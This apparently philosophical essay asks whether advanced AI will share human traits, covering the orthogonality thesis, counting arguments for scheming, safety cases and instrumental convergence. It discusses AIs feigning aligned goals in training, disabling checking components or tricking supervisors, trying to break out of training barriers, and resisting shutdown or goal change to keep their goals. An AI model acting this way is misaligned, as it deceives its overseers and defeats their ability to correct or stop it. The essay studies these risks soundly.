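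The stronger conclusion requires a further premise about how people will make the mind. Bostrom offers one when he writes that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. This was reasonable in 2012 if programmers would have to write out the goal by hand, since nobody knows how to write down everything humans care about. It is less obviously true of systems that learn from human examples. Whether forecasters may call a trait improbable because they know of no cause for it depends partly on who bears the burden of proof, the subject of the next section.

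### The bug-eyed monster

Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky used these covers to illustrate anthropomorphism, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. The artist saw her attractiveness as a fact about her, like her height, and so assumed the monster would want her.

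According to If Anyone Builds It, the artist imagined being the monster, as people do when they predict one another, and so gave it human desires. A monster that wanted to mate with a pine tree would have seemed absurd, but to the monster that desire might have been no stranger than the human ones.

The template argument explains why we shouldn't assume that the monster wants the woman. Men who desired women left descendants, which is one reason why so many men desire them. The monster's ancestors left descendants by mating with other monsters, so that cause is missing. We can also draw the stronger conclusion that the monster probably doesn't want the woman, but only because we have added a premise about its history. Selection would have favoured monsters that desired their own kind, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if a human happened to appeal to the same taste.

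The monster also evolved, so the example is a reason not to use humans as a template even for other evolved minds. Knowing that a mind evolved can still help predict what it wants. Bostrom would not be very surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, air, injury, predators or its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent free-riders. A forecaster could therefore reasonably guess that the monster wants a mate, while doubting that it wants the one shown on the magazine cover. Bostrom argues that an AI need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

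Even the guess about the monster's tastes could be wrong if something other than its ancestry had shaped them. Hand-raised birds, for example, sometimes court humans as adults. Their upbringing has given them a desire that selection did not favour, and a monster raised on Earth might surprise us in the same way.

### Kasparov's misjudgement

Kasparov made the opposite mistake. In 1989 an interviewer reminded him that computers had already won games against two leading grandmasters, Portisch and Larsen, but he still called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous. He said a machine would always be a tool to help players prepare, and asked whether anyone could imagine one writing a novel or conducting the interview.

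On 10 February 1996, in the first game of their match, Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against Kasparov. The sacrifice opened up the board and damaged Kasparov's pawn structure, but he could see no forced way for Deep Blue to win the material back. He wrote afterwards that he might have played the same move on instinct. The move "stunned" him and changed his mind, because he had thought a computer would never play it, being unable to judge the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure.

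Deep Blue had no instinct for pawn structures, but it examined so many continuations that the long-term effects showed up when it compared positions a few moves later. Kasparov had assumed that because humans need intuition to find such a move, anything without intuition would miss it. But humans rely on intuition partly because they cannot search through millions of positions, and a machine that can may not need it. If Anyone Builds It compares his mistake to expecting a robot arm to fail without blood, as a human arm would.

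Kasparov learned from the game, but only to a limited extent. For the rest of the match, he tried to avoid giving the computer concrete targets. He concluded that Deep Blue's intelligence was weird and inflexible, and that he would remain champion of both humans and machines for a few more years, but he did so for little more than one.

Deep Blue shows that a machine can play world-class chess without human intuition, but not that other chess machines will lack anything like it. The best programs today, such as Stockfish, contain neural networks that judge a position without looking ahead, which is roughly what Kasparov thought a strong player had to do. Engineers added these networks because they make the programs play better. So somebody who watched Deep Blue win in 1997 and predicted that chess programs would never have anything like intuition would also have been wrong.

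### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to final goals in his orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which almost every point represents a possible agent. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

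One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that its beliefs about what is good would motivate it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have denied this, because he thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh them. It might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or have a design so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

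In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the thesis at greater length. He begins by admitting that it is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and an agent cannot have such a goal at every level of intelligence. Nor could an agent function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was. Armstrong excludes such cases and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

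Armstrong opens with evidence from humans. Darwin, Newton and Shirō Ishii were all intelligent, but Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Ishii is on Armstrong's list of scientists who did evil. Such examples can show that intelligence does not guarantee good character, but not that the two are unrelated, because Armstrong picked the names to illustrate the range. Aaronson, who thinks that intelligence and goodness tend to go together in humans, could accept every example without changing his view.

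Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe there is some goal that no highly capable agent could have. If so, a human society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and vast resources. Neither training nor evolution on any planet could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and for most goals they are. For example, it is hard to see what would stop a society from building, within a million years, a highly capable agent that wanted to count grains of sand.

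He adds an argument about oracles, by which he means hypothetical superintelligences that accurately answer questions about the world. Suppose somebody connects one to an ordinary, human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the oracle which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, and takes that option. Together, they pursue the goal with superhuman skill. Anyone who thinks that a superintelligence could not pursue this goal must therefore think that nobody could build an oracle.

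A critic could accept this and still predict that the oracle would refuse to help, because anything so intelligent would care about the consequences of its answers. But the critic would have to explain why the ability to predict accurately should always come with such scruples. Armstrong points out that any superintelligence must be able to work out the consequences of its possible actions, and it would be odd if this general skill could be used only for certain goals.

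Armstrong argues against people who expect the goals of superintelligences to converge on a small set, usually a moral one. Designers who wanted some other goal would try to prevent this, he says, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts every time, even when they saw it coming. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He acknowledges that his argument is less effective against the milder claim that a superintelligence could not have some kinds of goal. Designers often fail to get the goals they want, but this does not support convergence, since their mistakes could just as well produce a wider range of goals.

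Like the template argument, the thesis supports only a modest conclusion. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for the agents that people could build, though he thinks he has made it more likely. Bostrom writes in a note that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be very hard in practice, even if a superintelligence with that goal is possible. Armstrong writes that particular teams will build the first advanced AIs by particular methods, and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For those teams, the thesis is mainly a warning that an AI won't have good goals just because it is intelligent. The thesis is compatible with Aaronson's view that a paperclip-loving superintelligence is possible but unlikely.

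### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that people who use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI is dangerous rely on two meanings of "intelligence". Häggström (2021) sets out their case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* before replying to it. When people warn that a superintelligence could escape human control, they mean an agent with general intelligence, one that exceeds humans in virtually every kind of thinking. But they use "intelligence" to mean only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has, when they claim that it can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that because humans reason about ethics, a general superintelligence would be better at that too, and would surely notice that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong.

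Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear AI readily imagine this machine concluding that it could win by robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They never seem to imagine it concluding that killing all humans would be bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

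Häggström, a mathematician, agrees that a superintelligence could think about whether killing is bad, but denies that it would have to reach the same answer as humans. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad in itself, and a clever machine will not conclude otherwise, because that would be false. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the machine may well agree that killing everyone is bad, but it has no reason to care.

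He also explains why reflection would usually leave an agent's final goal unchanged. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems. It hasn't switched yet, so it would judge the change by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard the switch is nearly always a mistake. There are exceptions, for example if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI adopted the new goal, and offered 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first AI would then change its goal because it expected more paperclips as a result.

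The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine built to make paperclips could not overcome its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have such a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

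The answer could fail if three claims are all true: there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone wants (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström is sceptical that they are all true, but he does not rule it out.

Müller and Cannon have a better case if the agent has no fixed final goal. Häggström's reasoning works for an agent that has a definite goal and judges everything by it. Humans, by contrast, often do not know what they ultimately want, and they sometimes change their minds after reading a book or having a child. Häggström attributes this to confusion. But an artificial agent might be just as unsettled, especially if nobody wrote its goal down, and reflection could then change what it pursued. We would have to know a good deal about such an agent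 to predict what it would end up wanting.

Even if every superintelligence discovered and obeyed the true morality, it might not behave like a good person. Häggström, following Bostrom, discusses the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that obeyed it might convert all available matter into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so the superintelligence would have a moral reason to get rid of them.

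### Can every combination exist?

The features a mind might have cannot occur in every combination. Yampolskiy's summary of Sloman's 1984 paper contains 14 contrasts, such as whether a mind is mobile or stationary and whether it is aware of itself. If each were an independent two-way choice, there would be 2^14, or 16,384, kinds of mind. But the contrasts are not independent, because one is between serial and parallel minds, another includes fundamentally parallel minds, and no mind could be both serial and fundamentally parallel.

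Other combinations may be impossible for less obvious reasons. A graph of animals' body weight against the thickness of their legs has a point for an elephant with the legs of a spider, but such an elephant would collapse. Yampolskiy also reproduces a list of possible minds by the writer Kevin Kelly, which includes a vast mind that communicates faster than light, although physics as we know it forbids this. The same list includes a "super logic machine without emotion". We can describe such a machine just as easily, but we can't infer from this whether high intelligence requires emotion, or something that does the same job.

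This is a serious objection to anyone who assumes that every mind we can describe could be built. It is a weaker objection to the argument that evolved minds are not a template for all minds, which needs only one workable mind without the trait in question. Deep Blue shows that a system can excel at chess without loving the game. We have no equally clear example for general intelligence. The most versatile AI systems so far learned largely from human writing, so when they behave like humans, we cannot tell whether intelligence requires that behaviour or they learned it from us.

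Armstrong tries to describe ways of building agents with unusual goals, rather than relying on a catalogue. One starts from the observation that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything without becoming less intelligent. An AI could contain both the gunman and the person threatened. A simple part would check progress towards some goal and delete the clever part if progress stopped. The clever part would then devote its abilities to that goal, whatever it was.

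This recipe might well work for an AI about as capable as a person. A much more capable one could find it easier to disable the checking part than to obey it, and the designer would end up with an agent that pursued its own survival. Armstrong concedes that another of his schemes, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, would similarly fail if the superintelligence could trick any group of human-level minds. His recipes make it plausible that intelligence can be combined with a very wide range of goals, but they are untested at the levels of intelligence people most want to know about.

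### Can a mind be intelligent with nothing to survive?

Deery (2020) argues in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines* that a species' survival needs most fundamentally shape its intelligence and are the proper measure of it. On this view, a crow is intelligent to the extent that its mind meets a crow's needs. Artificial systems have no such needs, so their makers would have to supply an equivalent, and Deery sees no clear way to do this with any of the main approaches to AI. He concludes that nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are.

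Much of this is compatible with the template argument. If evolution shapes intelligence as deeply as Deery thinks, then a mind with another origin should be very unlike an evolved one, and humans would be an even worse guide to it. The disagreement is about whether such a mind would count as intelligent. By Legg and Hutter's definition, it would if it could achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Someone who prefers Deery's measure can decline to call the system intelligent, but that wouldn't change what the system does, and we would still need to predict it.

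Deery's argument is a stronger objection if we read it as predicting that a system without survival needs will never achieve much outside a narrow field. There would then be no highly capable non-evolved minds whose behaviour we need to predict. The progress of language models since 2020 counts against this prediction. They can now write, program and carry out plans across many subjects, although they have never had to find food or escape a predator.

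Deery could reply that these systems learned from people who did have such needs, so survival has indirectly shaped their intelligence. That would be a reason to expect some human-like traits in language models, but it would apply only to minds that learned from evolved ones.

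## Who bears the burden of proof

Suppose Ben expects future AIs to get bored by dull work, because clever people do. Clara says they won't, and David says nobody can know. These are different kinds of claim and call for different evidence, though each person may insist that the others have to prove their case.

Anyone who claims that an AI will resemble humans in some respect needs to name something that would cause the resemblance. For example, humans get bored, but whatever causes boredom in humans may be absent in an AI. An AI might still get bored if any agent with limited time needs a signal to stop doing something useless, or if it picks up the habit from people.

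Clara claims that an AI will differ from humans in a specific way. She could support this with facts about how people build the AI, or by arguing that boredom is only one of very many ways a mind could respond to dull work. She needs more evidence if she also says what the AI will do instead. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, objects that they predict AIs with preferences very different from ours without offering a theory that data could refute. It is reasonable to ask for such a theory, because almost any odd behaviour would seem to confirm that an AI is alien. People who make this claim should therefore say which human preferences will be missing, and in what kind of system.

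David's claim is less modest than it sounds. It covers every method of prediction, including those nobody has tried, so a single reliable forecast would refute it. If he means only that he doesn't know, he has nothing to prove, but he gives Ben and Clara no reason to change their minds.

If Clara persuades Ben that human boredom is poor evidence about AIs, she still needs a reason to expect AIs that never get bored.

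### Antipredictions

Clara may need less evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky explained why in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), using a news story about a new Australian lottery. A reporter asked a man in the street about his chances of winning, and he said "Fifty-fifty," because either he would win or he wouldn't.

In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 45, a ticket covers one of 8,145,060 combinations. Telling a ticket holder "you won't win" rules out only that one combination, though he might protest that nobody can prove it. Yudkowsky calls this kind of forecast an antiprediction. It sounds bold because people give the narrow possibility far more attention than its probability deserves.

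Yudkowsky applies the idea to the aliens in television series, who tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. Someone who says that real aliens won't look like this is making an antiprediction. He also antipredicts that aliens will have no sense of humour. He thinks this sounds like a very specific claim because people imagine that minds have humour by default, and that an alien would need some special feature to lack it. In his view, the claim is only that an alien mind will probably fall outside the small part of the space of possible minds that contains humour.

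The comparison with the lottery is weaker here, because we know how many combinations a lottery has and that each is equally likely, but nobody has a list of alien minds or knows how often evolution produces one that jokes. Yudkowsky therefore still needs to give some evidence that humour is rare among such minds.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a similar objection in the comments. He thought it reasonable to expect humour in an unfamiliar mind, because useful traits will be common among minds, and humans probably have a good share of the common traits. Even a trait that looks like a human oddity can be useful. Rhyme, for example, helps people remember a poem, and it would help any creature whose memory links words that sound alike.

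Another commenter answered that the problems humour solves almost certainly have many other solutions, so a mind that faced them might still lack humour. Some evolved minds wouldn't face those problems at all. A creature that lived alone, for example, seems unlikely to gain anything from a sense of humour.

Shulman's argument also leaves open what share of human traits are common among minds. Suppose ten traits are so useful that each occurs in 90 per cent of minds, while 10,000 oddities each occur in 1 per cent. A typical mind would have nine of the useful traits and 100 of the oddities. Humans would then have nearly all the common traits, as Shulman expects, but a human trait picked at random would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being common. With 100 possible oddities instead of 10,000, the chance would be 90 per cent. To find out whether humour is a common trait or an oddity,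 we would have to study what it does for humans and what else could do the same job.

### How to divide the possibilities

The man in the street and Yudkowsky both used the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The man applied it to winning and not winning, and Yudkowsky applied it to the combinations of balls. Yudkowsky got the right answer because he knew something about the machine. The principle does not determine how to divide up the possibilities.

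Yudkowsky's essay contains a more doubtful example, about whether an AI might go from less than human to more than human ability in under a week. He points out that a week, which sounds absurdly fast for such a change, is about 10^49 Planck intervals (a tiny unit of time used in physics), and that the universe is about 10^61 Planck intervals old. Spreading probability evenly over those 61 factors of ten gives an 80 per cent chance that the change takes less than a week, while spreading it evenly over all the weeks since the Big Bang gives a chance of about one in 700 billion. Yudkowsky calls his version of the argument naive, and neither calculation uses any information about AI.

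The same difficulty arises in geometry. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an online forum post, uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about a circle and a triangle with three equal sides whose corners lie on the circle. The problem is to find how likely a random chord, meaning a straight line between two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

If you choose the chord's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord.

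How closely a new agent's mind is likely to resemble ours also depends on how traits are linked. Suppose the agent has an even chance of having each of ten human traits, such as humour, boredom and pride. If the traits are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that it has between three and seven of them, so we should expect a mind that is partly like ours. The chance that it has all ten is only (1/2)^10, or about 0.1 per cent, but this isn't strong support for expecting an alien mind, because the chance that it has none is the same.

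Now suppose that the ten traits have a common cause, which has a probability of one half. The agent has all of them if the cause is present and none if it is absent. Each trait still has an even chance, but the chance of all ten is now one half instead of 1/1024. This hardly changes if each trait also has an independent even chance of appearing when the cause is absent. The chance of all ten is then 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/1024), or about 0.5005.

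Every version of the example has 1,024 possible combinations of traits. Ten more traits would raise that to over a million, and an agent with independent traits would have less than one chance in a million of having them all. With the common cause, the chance would still be about one half. So we can't tell how human an agent will be from the number of possible minds. We need to know whether anything links the traits, as training on human writing might.

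### Counting arguments about AI

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith used a counting argument in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to pursue its own. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it can behave well until it has a chance to pursue that goal. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

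Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network overfits when it learns its training examples but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to fail on new examples than to get them right, so the same reasoning implies that networks should nearly always overfit.

They illustrate this with a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers. The number of rules that give the right answer to all 992 problems has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those rules get nearly every other problem wrong. But trained networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

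Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and found some that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary training started in the same region and reached a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new examples. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not pick at random from the networks that fit the data, so counting those networks cannot show which one we will get.

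Belrose and Pope also doubt that we should be counting goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to causes, not to the things they explain. Someone could then spread probability evenly over an AI's goals if a goal were a separate component that drove everything the AI did. But Belrose and Pope think that talk of an AI's goals is usually just a way of describing patterns in its behaviour, and that we can best predict those patterns by looking at the behaviour in the training data.

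The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, building on a comment by Evan Hubinger, later replied that the parody should count settings of a network's weights instead of rules. Simple rules correspond to more settings than complicated ones do, so we should expect the network to learn addition, which is much simpler than a long table of arbitrary answers. But the simplest goal an AI could have would almost certainly be a bad one, and a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was.

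Byrnes limits his argument to AIs that understand their situation and can plan a deception. For AIs that can't, he agrees that counting provides negligible evidence.

Another participant asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but a guess close to 60 per cent is almost certainly nearly right. Defenders of counting answer that friendly goals have a tiny share under every reasonable weighting. If they are right, the argument survives, but it now depends on claims about what training favours.

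The 2026 post's writer had the same dispute with a commenter and replied with an example from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but natural selection often favours legs, so it would be a mistake to expect clever animals to lack them. The writer says we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that favours AIs that don't kill us, and accepts that counting is still some evidence. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, more harshly compares such arguments to those of creationists, who calculate that a working protein could never arise by chance. The comparison is fair to anyone who treats all goals as equally likely, but not to Byrnes, who tries to account for how training works.

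Belrose and Pope have a good case against treating all goals as equally likely, but they go too far when they conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't provide evidence against it. They do briefly offer some evidence against it. For example, networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This evidence is relevant, but it is too weak to justify such a low probability.

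### Economic models without human traits

In 2008 Yudkowsky complained that the economist Robin Hanson filled his forecasts about AI with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists usually hear the opposite complaint, that their agents are too unlike humans. Unless they have a reason to be more realistic, economists assume that people are identical, live forever, know everything, make no mistakes and have stable, selfish desires. Hanson writes that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

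He is willing to add details where they matter, such as the fact that AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. They might also reveal the inside of their minds to prove they were sincere. But he sees no need to start again with a new theory.

This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, since a model that leaves out humour, pride and affection can't be relying on them. Hanson still has to defend the assumptions he keeps, one of which is that somebody enforces deals. Yudkowsky thought that an economy of truly selfish people would collapse or need vastly more policing, while Hanson thinks it would need only somewhat more. A commenter asked why superintelligent agents with unknown motives would keep respecting property rights that humans had set up.

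The economic model isn't enough to answer that question. It predicts that a selfish trader will pay for goods when stealing them would leave him worse off, for instance because the police would punish him. If the trader is too powerful for anyone to punish, the same model predicts theft. So Hanson can predict peaceful trade with AIs only if he has a separate reason to think someone will be able to hold them to their agreements.

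### The claim that nothing can be predicted

In their essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to David's position. They argue that predicting what an AI will do is a more basic problem than giving it good values, because we can't know that its values are good without knowing what it will bring about. They accept that nobody needs to foresee each move of a Go program, but they doubt that anyone can establish that a highly intelligent system's behaviour will lead only to acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives.

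Their main argument assumes that an intelligent system cannot be certain how its deliberation (its weighing of reasons for and against an action) will end before going through it. If there were a fairly simple method for predicting with certainty whether a highly intelligent AI would act safely, the AI could run the method on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. This contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such method can exist.

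One weakness of the argument is that a method could establish safety without predicting a decision, as the list of legal moves did for the chess networks of Ruoss and colleagues. If every option open to an AI were harmless, it could know that it would act safely and still have to deliberate about which option to choose. The argument does not rule out restricting an AI's options in this way outside a game.

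The argument also applies only to certainty, so it doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts of what an AI will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that people often predict their own decisions with high probability. One can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. But they argue that when the stakes are this high, a probabilistic forecast should come with a provable margin of error, which nobody can currently supply. That is a reason to want better forecasts before taking a risk, but it doesn't make the existing ones worthless.

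Despite these concessions, they write that the behaviour of systems more intelligent than us lies behind an "epistemic event horizon", and they decline to give a probability of catastrophe. A few sentences later, they write that their argument is a reason to think catastrophe more likely.

If nothing about such systems were predictable, nobody could say that a bad outcome is "more likely", because total ignorance supports that claim no better than it supports the forecast that everything will be fine. On a more charitable reading, someone may already have estimated the risk and lowered the estimate because they expected alignment research to help. If the argument shows that the research will help less than they thought, they should raise the estimate again. But their original estimate of the risk was itself a prediction.

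Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also claim there is no reason to believe that the lessons a model learns from human feedback will carry over to new situations. This claim is too strong. A participant in the debate about counting points out that language models trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. This is some evidence that such lessons carry over, although it does not show that they will in a superintelligence.

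Very few people are completely agnostic when they have to choose. A commenter on the 2026 post imagined a bet on a superintelligence in another world, whose actions can't affect us. You receive a billion dollars if it doesn't kill everyone there, and pay one cent if it does. Anyone who cares only about the expected winnings should accept if they think the chance of survival is greater than about one in a hundred billion. Most people would surely accept, so they must have some opinion about the odds. The writer of the post replied that a person can accept lopsided bets like this one and still refuse any bet close to even odds. David could reasonably say the same, but he would be admitting that he can predict something.

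### When someone has to decide

People in an argument can suspend judgement until they have more evidence, but a developer with a finished AI system must either release it or hold it back, and each choice has consequences.

Suppose that holding back a safe system would lose 1 unit of benefit, and that releasing a dangerous one would do 1,000 units of harm. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, releasing it has the lower expected loss only when 1,000 × p is less than 1 − p, so p must be below 1/1001, or about 0.1 per cent. A developer who is 99 per cent sure that the system is safe should therefore hold it back. This is the best reason to place the burden of proof on those who want to use highly intelligent AI, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, and it doesn't depend on the claim that such AI is unpredictable.

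The calculation still depends on a forecast. Nobody asks the maker of a pocket calculator to prove that it won't destroy civilisation, because nobody has given a good reason to think that it might. So people who want developers to prove that a system is safe must first show that serious harm is a realistic possibility, which is much easier than showing that it is probable. The threshold also depends on the harm done by delay. If holding back a safe system did 100 units of harm, for example because the system would have cured diseases, the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent.

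Companies in several industries already have to argue that what they build is safe. They do this with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed requiring safety cases for developing the most advanced AI systems as well as for releasing them.

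OpenAI adopted much of this idea in September 2026, two months after some of its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

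A safety case doesn't have to predict everything a model will do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training, so it restricts what the model can reach. It recommends training frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If the barriers hold, they limit the damage whatever the model tries to do. But the safety case then depends on predicting that a very capable model won't get through them. Failed attempts by today's strongest models are good evidence about models of similar ability, but weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

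It also matters who decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports (*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, 2026). A single-manager veto is stricter than a majority vote, but the managers all work for the company that wants to train the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company is "excited by ideas like independent auditors", according to The Free Press Journal (*'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, 2026).

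In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to focus on how well people can monitor a model. One reason it gives for a shared rule is that a developer that demands strong evidence from itself may lose ground to competitors that don't. That September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

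## Whether capable agents share goals with evolved ones whatever their origin

A developer writing a safety case wants to know whether a model is likely to resist shutdown, even if its final goals are uncertain. Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker see no general reason to expect resistance. They think animals try to survive and to dominate one another because natural selection favoured those that did, and that a system built by engineers would lack these motives.

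The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any final goal gives a capable agent a reason to survive and gather resources. If they are right, built agents will share some goals with evolved ones, though for a different reason. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite Pinker and LeCun among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking AI are anthropomorphic, and try to clarify the dispute with mathematics.

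Both sides can agree that a built system need not fear death, but they disagree about whether it would usually have some other reason to avoid shutdown.

### What instrumental convergence claims

Omohundro used the term "basic drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge, like hunger, that willpower can sometimes resist. An agent could protect itself without any urge, the way people back up their files.

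In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims that survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these things.

His argument about survival applies to an agent whose goal extends into the future. Suppose an agent wants a forest to grow back over the next twenty years. If it still exists in ten years, it can replace trees that have died, so it has a reason to survive until then even if it places no value on its own existence. The argument fails if the agent could do nothing more for the forest, or if its continued existence would harm the forest. The agent must also be intelligent enough to recognise the reason.

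The step from the first part of the thesis to the second is the weaker one. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Likewise, an agent that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to start by hoarding resources, because that would delay the milk.

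One reply is that acquiring resources could have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so anyone who says this is assuming something about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because greater ability reduces the time a project takes and the risk of failure, whatever the agent wants. But we still need to know how much the agent minds the remaining time and risk.

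It also matters how far an agent would go to get money or power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that he hopes to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world. So anyone who predicts a catastrophe from instrumental convergence has to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad's comparison is less reassuring for an agent with none of his scruples, which the orthogonality thesis allows. But assuming such an agent makes the forecast depend on its final goals, which the convergence argument was supposed to let us ignore.

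Power can be hard to compare without knowing an agent's goal. A ship gives more power to an agent that wants to map the seabed, and a laboratory gives more to one that wants to cure malaria. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but, for this reason, may have limited predictive use. He thinks it is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that controlled almost everything would have both the ship and the laboratory.

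### How an instrumental reason differs from a fear of death

An agent that wants to survive only so that it can achieve its goal will behave differently from a frightened animal. For example, an agent whose only goal is to look after a forest has no reason to mind being replaced by another that would do it just as well. Bostrom notes that software agents may be able to make exact copies of themselves, so the survival of any particular copy may not matter much to their goals.

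Such an agent would often care more about keeping its goal than about surviving. Most people, by contrast, would rather change their minds about forests than die. The forest agent might choose to shut down and leave an identical copy in charge rather than keep running after engineers gave it a new goal, because only the copy would still protect the trees. Häggström's paperclip-making AI refuses to become a protector of ecosystems by the same reasoning.

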